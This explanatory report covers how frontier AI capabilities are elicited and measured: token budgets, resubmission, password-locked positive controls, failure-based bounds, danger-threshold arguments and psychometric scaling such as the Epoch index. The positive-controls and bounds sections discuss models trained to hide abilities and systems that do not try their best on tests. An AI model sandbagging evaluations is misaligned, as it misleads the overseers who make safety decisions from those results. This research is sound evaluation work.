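A better scaffold can give a model tools, a way to keep notes and a routine for checking its work. But once a scaffold is good enough, a more elaborate one may add little. Model Evaluation & Threat Research, or METR (2026), compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples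 from its results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in only 14.5%. Developers built the commercial scaffolds for work alongside a person, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. The comparison doesn't show how much worse a model would do without a scaffold.

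Repeated attempts help whenever a model succeeds only some of the time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can find out by running the code, but a student with ten different answers to a history question doesn't know which to hand in.

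*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores rise when models can resubmit answers within a single run. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. In some runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in others it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have answered by trying each option.

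They counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no feedback. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who takes the final answer would therefore get worse results than the reported score indicates.

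They also tested larger token budgets, which let a model reason for longer and take more steps, and tried splitting a fixed budget among ten separate runs. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except the budget gain for HealthBench, which is in points on that benchmark's scale. The gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten shorter runs instead of one |
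|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

No single method was best everywhere. On HealthBench, ten separate runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, but an evaluator who tried only larger budgets would have concluded that there was almost nothing left to elicit. The FrontierMath figures are imprecise because they come from only twelve problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

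Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can reveal abilities that no prompt has brought out, but it can also add abilities the model didn't have.

### Scores as a function of computation

In some fields, the token budget affects performance enough to change what a test result means. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A 50-million-token run cost around $10 on average, so money was not a good reason to stop at 2 million, although a full evaluation requires many runs.

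AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same logarithmic growth in performance on simulated attacks against whole networks, with no plateau. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of cybersecurity task at which they succeed 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Estimated progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

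Part of this effect has little to do with better thinking. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks need more tokens anyway. A large program, for example, takes more tokens to write than a small one. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

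Extra computation doesn't help on every task. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack.

McFadyen and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a curve has flattened. They compare the score y at the largest budget tested with the score at half that budget:

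g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate, g, is the number of percentage points a model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if growth continued at the same rate. The researchers call a value below 1 weak growth. If a score rises from 40% at 5 million tokens to 43% at 10 million, g is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10, so the test stopped too early. All six models tested on TerminalBench still had a g above 1 at the token cap, as did all ten models tested on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

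A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer rather than because it ran out of tokens. More tokens could hardly have helped those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model toward new approaches might have.

Budgets can also change how models rank, depending on which models are compared. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four small or medium-sized open models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8k's grade-school math problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS was clearly the best of the four at 1,024 and above. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model came first at 512 tokens with 21%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model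 probably led because it finished more of its answers than the others did.

Cut-off answers explain some of the other reversals too. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS had the highest score on a set of competition mathematics problems, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems that all four models finished. Qwen may therefore have been better at the mathematics, even though GPT-OSS was better at answering within the limit.

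More tokens could also make a model perform worse. Even after the researchers excluded cut-off answers, LLaMA-3 8B answered 19% of the GPQA questions correctly at one token budget and wrongly at a larger one. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, a model doesn't always perform best under the most generous conditions.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested stronger models at three reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from the lowest setting to the highest, while GPT-5.4 stayed within 3.7 points across all three. GPT-5.4 was ahead throughout, but its lead shrank from about 25 points to about 4. A company choosing between the two would pick GPT-5.4 at any setting, but its estimate of how much the choice matters would depend heavily on which setting it tested.

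These results favor reporting a curve of score against budget over a single score. METR (2026) reviewed the alternatives. If the curve flattens early, the score at any generous budget is enough. If it keeps rising, an evaluator can instead report the cost of reaching a fixed score, how fast the score is rising, or the budget up to which the model matches or beats a person who spends the same amount. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that held scaffolds and token budgets fixed and reported costs alongside ability estimates. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but a fixed budget gives only one point on each model's curve.

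The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. An attacker with little money would stop at the budget where it is lowest. An evaluator who stopped there could underestimate the limit of what a model can do, because the model may solve the hardest tasks only with a much larger budget.

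### Positive controls

If a model still fails after an evaluator has tried every available elicitation method, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the methods were too weak. Chemists have the same problem when a test for a poison comes back negative, so they check the test on a positive control, a sample known to contain the poison. For elicitation, the positive control is a model known to have a capability that it doesn't normally display.

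Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming, they started with a capable model of 7 billion parameters. They trained it to give good answers to prompts with the password and to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts without it. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and explaining errors in code. They could then try to restore the hidden ability without using the password, knowing from the model's score with the password how much ability it had.

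Fine-tuning on good answers worked very well. When the model had to write long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. On the code explanations, training on reference answers left a large gap, probably because the hidden ability came from a stronger kind of training than imitation.

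The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed it but often remained far below its own hidden level, however many examples it was given. This is a problem for tests of abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples of such abilities.

If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognize them, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It recovered less in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, which left few successes to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from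 a model locked to produce random text.

A good result on a positive control carries over to a real model only if the real model's ability is about as easy to elicit as the control's. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence on this using tiny models that had to apply a series of simple functions to a string of digits. They locked some models after the models had learned the full task, and others from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that perform below their ability for other reasons. That study had only ten test models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often such methods would fail.

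### Revealing a capability or teaching one

Researchers who fine-tune a password-locked model know that it had the ability beforehand. When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, the training could have either revealed a capability or taught one. The same doubt arose when fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems brought older models level with newer ones on GSM8k.

One way to test whether a model already had an ability is to use very few examples. A single solved programming problem can show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but it can't teach programming. If the score jumps after one example and then stays level, the model almost certainly had the ability already. A slow rise is harder to interpret. The locked models needed hundreds of MMLU questions to recover knowledge they had by construction, so needing many examples does not prove the training taught something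 new.

Another test is to train on one topic and measure performance on a different one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others as well as examples from all of them did. When they locked a model's programming and mathematics abilities behind passwords, training in one also improved the other, even if the passwords were different. Mathematics problems could hardly have taught the model to program, so the improvement must have come mostly from abilities it already had.

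This test can also miss a hidden ability. When the researchers trained a locked model on a subject they had never locked, its performance in the locked subjects improved little, even though it still had those abilities. So although improvement after unrelated training is good evidence that a capability was present, a lack of improvement is poor evidence that it was absent.

As a routine check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's poor answers, expecting no effect. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Whatever the explanation, the locked models are unlikely to have learned better skills from those answers.

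The most direct control would be to give the same examples to a comparison model known to lack the capability. Suppose the model under test rises from 10% to 70%, and the comparison model, which was never trained on the subject, rises from 10% to 15%. The comparison model gained only 5 points from the examples, so most of the other model's 60-point gain probably came from an ability it already had. If the comparison model rises to 60% instead, both models probably learned most of the ability from the examples.

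Even with this control, a model that lacks the target capability may learn it quickly because it has related skills. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who knows no Italian learns it much faster than a Japanese speaker does. To rule this out, the comparison model should match the tested one in everything except the target capability, which is feasible with tiny models trained from scratch but very hard with large ones.

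In many cases there may be no sharp boundary between revealing a skill and teaching it, so it might be more informative to report how much training a model needs to reach a given score. If outsiders can fine-tune a model, and it needs only ten examples to write working malware, it poses nearly the same danger whether the examples revealed the skill or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability only if a reasonable prompt can bring it out. That suits a model that people can use only through a company's interface. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with suitable hardware can train it further, so fine-tuning should count as a reasonable condition too.

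### No successes in sixty attempts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 60 dangerous tasks and it fails them all. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a model fails all of about 60 attempts at a task, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 5%. This upper limit is close to 3/n for n attempts with no successes, so it takes about 300 failures to get below 1%.

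A success rate below 5% may not be low enough. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail 60 times in a row about 9% of the time, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts with it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for tasks such as breaking into a computer, where an attacker may lose little by failing and success is obvious.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt provides new information. Sixty attempts might consist of five runs on each of twelve tasks. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeated runs add nothing, and the evaluator has only twelve observations. The upper limit on the share of tasks that the model can solve is then 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

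A far more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the conditions tried. One of AISI's simulated network attacks, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred failures at 10 million tokens would have correctly put the success rate at that budget below 3%, but neither they nor any further attempts at 10 million would have bounded the success rate at 50 million.

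Positive controls can help with this, because they show how often the methods find a capability that is there. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of having some capability, and the methods have found it in nine of ten models known to have it. If they then find nothing in the new model, the chance that it has the capability falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

Ten models is a small sample, though. A result of nine out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 56%, and at that rate the remaining chance would be about 31%. The calculation also depends on the ten models resembling the new one.

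A system might not try its best on a test, so failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability, even after thorough elicitation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that every statement about such a system's capability would carry an error that nobody can measure. The safety argument it examines avoids this problem by relying on protections that don't depend on how capable the system is, including physical safeguards and checks on the code the system produces.

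### Arguing that a model is below a danger threshold

Developers have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold without being able to test it under every condition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

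No benchmark directly measures whether a model can replace rare experts, so Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence. For the earlier Mythos Preview model, the company had experts probe for dangerous abilities, ran trials of how much the model helped people with virology protocols and with planning a biological catastrophe, and used automated tests.

An argument from such evidence to "below the threshold" usually takes this form:

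1. A model above the threshold would be able to do certain tasks.
2. The model failed at those tasks, or did them much less well than the experts it would have to replace.
3. The elicitation was good enough that the model would have done better if it could.
4. The model is therefore below the threshold.

The first premise requires a theory of what makes weapons development hard. If the evaluators choose a task that isn't necessary, a model could fail it and still be dangerous. The elicitation gap affects the third premise. A developer can allow for the gap with a safety margin, treating a model as dangerous well before its score reaches the level that would indicate the capability. AISI's example of a rise from 5% to 30% suggests how wide the margin may have to be if the evaluator tests only at a small budget.

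For biology, it has become harder to judge how far models are below the threshold. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. It placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too, "with some uncertainty".

A narrow margin is less worrying if progress is steady. Anthropic relied partly on a trend in assessing its separate threshold for automating AI research, arguing that Mythos 5 was well below the company's engineers and was improving at about the expected rate. If each new model improves a little on the last, a developer can expect some warning before one crosses a threshold, but a sudden jump would give none. Tests of the next model might still detect the jump after training, but only if the tasks were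 hard enough and the elicitation thorough enough to reveal it. One partial remedy is to set warning levels below the threshold in advance, each with its own consequences, so that a developer has to act on partial evidence before the final judgment.

A developer can also reverse the burden of proof by adding safeguards unless testing can rule out a dangerous capability. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Similarly, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, but still gave Claude Fable 5.1, a related model, the same biological safeguards as an earlier Fable model.

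This policy makes an undetected capability less dangerous, but it also restricts some models that don't have the capability. For example, safeguards in biology may block questions from legitimate researchers. The policy also works only while the safeguards are effective. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could still go undetected before release.

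## Inferring ability levels from patterns of right and wrong answers

An evaluator who knows which items a model solved still has to infer its level of ability, even if every right answer reflects real ability and the elicitation was thorough. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests, offers several methods for this. The methods make different assumptions about how ability leads to right answers, so they can produce different estimates from the same marks.

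### True scores, abilities and skills

Classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century, treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The true score is the average that a test taker would get on infinitely many equivalent tests. The errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with the true score, so strong test takers are no luckier than weak ones. In this theory, "more capable" means having a higher long-run average on tests of the same kind, and every item counts equally. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI benchmarks implicitly rely on this theory because they report plain averages. The theory doesn't separate ability from test difficulty, so the maze solver that scored 84% on one test and 40% on another has two true scores, one for each kind of test.

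Item response theory does separate them. Its usual formula is

P = σ(aθ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the chance of a right answer, and θ now stands for the test taker's ability, which is a latent variable, the quantity that stands for a construct in a statistical model. The number b reflects how hard the item is, and a, the item's discrimination, controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A more capable AI model has a better chance on every item with a positive a. If a is 2 and b is 0, a test taker with ability 1 succeeds 88% of the time and one with ability −1 succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the same two succeed 62% and 38% of the time, so the item does little to distinguish them.

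Evaluators usually don't know these numbers in advance. They collect many models' answers to many items and use software to find the abilities and item values that best explain all the answers. An item gets a high difficulty value (b) if the models in the sample often fail it, whatever the reason, so an easy item with a wrong answer key can look hard.

Skill-mastery models, which psychologists call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the sliding scale with a checklist. Jo and Wilson's example is the item 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. The chance of a right answer is

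P = 1 − s if the test taker has every skill the item requires

P = g otherwise

The slip rate s allows for careless mistakes, and the guess rate g allows for luck and shortcuts. Suppose s is 5% and g is 25%, and a model correctly answers three items that each require the same two skills. A model with both skills would do this 86% of the time, and a model missing one of them would do it less than 2% of the time. An evaluator who started with even odds should be about 98% confident that the model has both skills.

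In a skill-mastery model, one AI system is more capable than another if it has all of the other's skills plus at least one more. If one system can only add and another can only subtract, neither counts as more capable. Some versions of the model let skills depend on one another, or treat any one of an item's listed skills as enough when the item can be solved in several ways. All versions require the evaluator to decide which skills each item needs.

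### Two models that both score 50%

Suppose a test has four items of equal difficulty (b = 0). Two discriminate sharply between ability levels (a = 2), and two discriminate weakly (a = 0.5). One model solves only the first pair, and another solves only the second pair. Both models score 50% under classical test theory.

In item response theory, the usual estimate is the ability that would make the observed answers most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the first model, that probability is

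σ(2θ)² · (1 − σ(0.5θ))²

It is highest when the a values of the solved items add up to the total that the formula predicts:

4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ) = sum of a over the solved items

The sum is 4 for the first model and 1 for the second. The solutions are θ ≈ +0.86 and θ ≈ −0.86, so two models with the same score have ability estimates on opposite sides of zero.

Weak models solve weakly discriminating items almost as often as strong models do, so solving them is poor evidence of ability. If every item had the same discrimination parameter *a*, only the number of right answers would affect the estimate. A model that solved only hard items would then get the same estimate as a model that solved the same number of easy ones.

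Four items are too few to rank these models with any confidence. Each item adds a²P(1 − P) to the Fisher information about θ, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. At θ = 0.86, the total is about 1.15 and the standard error about 0.93. The gap of 1.72 between the models is only 1.3 times its own standard error.

More items of the same kinds would shrink the standard error, but they could also give the evaluator reason to doubt the estimate. Suppose there were 50 items of each kind and the first model still solved all the sharp ones and none of the weak ones. The standard error would fall to about 0.19. But a model with an ability of 0.86 should solve about 30 of the 50 weak items. Solving none would be strong evidence that those items depend on something else, which the second model has and the first lacks. A single ability would then misdescribe both models,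 however precisely the evaluator had estimated it.

### The unit is a convention

The numbers +0.86 and −0.86 have no natural unit. An evaluator can stretch the ability scale by any positive factor k and shift it by any amount m, as long as the item values change to match:

θ′ = kθ + m, a′ = a/k, b′ = b + am/k

The new values give a′θ′ − b′ = aθ − b, so every predicted probability stays the same. With k = 10 and m = 100, the two models have abilities of 108.6 and 91.4. The first number is 19% larger than the second, but a different shift would change that percentage, so it doesn't show that the first model is 19% more able.

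Evaluators often fix the scale by setting the average ability of the tested models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A model's ability estimate then depends on which other models are in the sample. If the evaluator adds ten stronger models and recalculates, the estimate falls, even though the model's answers have not changed.

Even the claim that two steps on the scale are equally large is partly a convention. Suppose an evaluator replaces θ with θ\* = e^θ and rewrites the formula as

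P = (θ\*)ᵃ / ((θ\*)ᵃ + eᵇ)

The predictions are again identical, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is now much larger than the first. No set of right and wrong answers could show which version is correct. Any such change keeps the models in the same order and leaves their predicted chances of answering particular items correctly the same.

### Errors that don't average out

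All three theories treat the unexplained part of a result as random, and none lets it favor particular models. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption. A person who misreads one question will probably read a rewording of it correctly, but a language model may do consistently worse with a certain phrasing. They propose adding terms to the classical formula:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

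The settings include temperature, and the context includes hidden instructions. If the same people write all the items in the same style, and that style lowers a model's score by 5 percentage points, the score will be 5 points too low whether the test has 100 items or 10,000. Adding items will narrow the error bars without removing this bias.

Their experiment with seven open models shows how large such effects can be. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Four tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard and four from LMEntry, a set of simple language tasks such as deciding which of two words rhymes with a third. Each question came in 20 versions with different instructions or layouts.

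The average over the 20 versions differed from the score on the original wording by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average with the original wording, but two models from the other families scored above theirs. On questions about causes, a small Gemma model outscored a larger one with the original wording, but the larger model did better with the rewordings.

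In a preliminary test on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, with five rewordings per question, the effects were generally smaller. Newer models may be even less sensitive to rewording. Averaging over rewordings helps only if they resemble the ways people would naturally ask the question, and nobody knows the full range of those. The "true score" is therefore an average over wordings that somebody chose.

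Jo and Wilson also used the seven models to compare the theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the category questions were harder. An evaluator could use the same answers to report that the model was equally good at both tasks or that it was better at word categories. Skill-mastery models instead estimated which skills each AI model had, and they gave the conflicting results on social reasoning described earlier.

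Item response theory also distinguished between some models that averages could not, and it needed fewer questions because the software chose the most informative item at each step. When θ is 0, a sharp item in the example above provides 16 times as much information as a weak one.

But "harder" in this experiment can only mean harder for these seven models, and seven is a small sample for judging the items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by simulating answers from models of known ability, under 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six real benchmarks. The older estimation methods sometimes could not handle benchmarks with very many items. Faster methods could, but they gave unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or when the abilities did not follow a bell curve. AI benchmarks often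 have both problems, because there are far fewer models than students taking a school exam, and the models tend to form clusters.

### How many capabilities are there?

An evaluator who suspects that a test involves several abilities can put more than one into the formula. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the standard way to do this, in which each model has a list of abilities and each item has a matching list of weights. With two abilities, the formula is

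P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

In a compensatory model, a high level of one ability can make up for a low level of another. This suits recognizing a person, an example from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), because one can do it by face or by voice. It doesn't suit calculating 3 + 4 − 1, because excellent addition can't make up for being unable to subtract.

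Factor analysis is a way to look for such abilities in the correlations between tests. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on another, a hidden factor may affect both. Suppose a factor correlates at 0.9 with a vocabulary test and 0.8 with a grammar test. If nothing else connects the two tests, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The analyst looks for the fewest factors that roughly reproduce all the correlations.

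For language models, that number has varied from study to study. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023: one by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), and one by Ilić, which found a single general factor. In 2025, Burnham analyzed a larger collection of benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one component that accounted for about half the variation in scores and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models high on the second component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

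Such disagreements arise partly because correlations depend on who takes the tests. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but among adults of the same age they are barely correlated. Similarly, if a sample includes both tiny and huge language models, the huge ones will do better on almost everything, and the analysis will show a strong general factor. Among models of similar size, the same tests might show several separate factors.

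A capability that all the models have, or that none of them has, can't appear as a factor, because it doesn't make their scores vary. Almost every item on an English-language benchmark requires reading English, but if every model in the sample can read it well, the analysis won't find a reading factor. For the same reason, researchers can't use factor analysis to anticipate a dangerous capability that no model has yet. This is one argument for basing scales on what the items demand instead.

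The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analyzes the performance of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without being given the purpose of each benchmark, the software found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. But Ai2 had chosen six reasoning benchmarks and ten from a safety suite. If those ten had tested translation instead, the software could hardly have found a safety dimension, and Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks might have produced other dimensions. The safety dimension is also closer to a propensity than to a capability, since it mostly reflects whether models comply with harmful requests.

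The results are still useful for checking what a particular test measures. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model got confused about who did what in a story, not that it relied on stereotypes. The method also correctly predicted 79% of the answers it had not seen, compared with 70% for predictions from the average score, which assume a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their overall success on new questions.

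Even with the models and tests fixed, the factors aren't unique. Suppose an analyst explains a set of correlations with two uncorrelated factors, one verbal and one mathematical. A colleague could replace them with their sum and difference, suitably scaled, and reproduce exactly the same correlations. The colleague would report a general ability and a tendency to be better with words than with numbers. Both accounts fit the scores equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as what happens when developers train a model on mathematics alone.

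### What the general factor stands for

Several of these analyses found a dominant factor, but it is unclear whether that factor is a capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size, a design choice that developers already know. Kearns analyzed scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, five factors seemed worth keeping, but one accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Size alone explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

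Kearns proposes a model in which size influences a set of capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The model also replaces the usual straight-line relation between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped curve. It produced two large factors in place of the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller factor explaining 14%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change seems to have come from the curve rather than from accounting for size. The number of large factors can thus depend on what shape the analyst assumes for the relation.

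The new factors were still related to size. Kearns's model predicted results on left-out tasks with less error on average than a rival method, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The general factor could still be a capability despite its link with size, because bigger models may be more capable, just as older children know more words. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something besides size also connects the tasks.

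In *AI Cartography*, a larger study of the same leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate general ability from what is specific to each benchmark. They used item-by-item answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks to compare six possible arrangements of factors, and preferred one with a general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose strongly with model size, while the factors specific to BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA hardly changed. So if a bigger model does better on either of these benchmarks, most of the gain probably reflects general improvement rather than improvement in a specific kind of reasoning.

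Hardy and colleagues also found that some pairs of items remained correlated after they had allowed for every factor, so the models shared patterns of behavior that none of the arrangements of factors explained. When they assigned items to benchmarks at random, the more flexible arrangements could still fit the data well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmarks' names correspond to distinct capabilities. Many of the 4,000 entries were also variants of the same few base models, which makes the sample less informative than 4,000 unrelated models would be.

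Still, the choice between an average and a general factor mattered in practice. When the researchers ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each one, the order was broadly similar to the leaderboard's (a correlation of 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The choice would therefore most affect a company that wants the very best model.

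Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and require separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. In the deep world, a high general score would be a good reason to expect success on a capability that no developer has worked on, but in the contingent world it would be no reason at all.

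Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

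### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI systems on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how it combines 41 benchmarks by comparing models that have taken several of them. The index applies the formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the earlier formula with b = αD. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

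Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and no information about release dates or computation. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of its level. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

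The table shows some of the values that Epoch AI used in a 2026 analysis of the trend, rounded to whole points.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 148–153 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
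| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 159–164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |

The intervals of the last three models overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't show which of them is most capable. Since September 2024, the highest value has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 173 as the best score of any model so far and gives Opus 4.5 a value of 152 instead of 150. Epoch refits the whole scale when new results arrive, so a model's value can change by a couple of points even if the model doesn't change.

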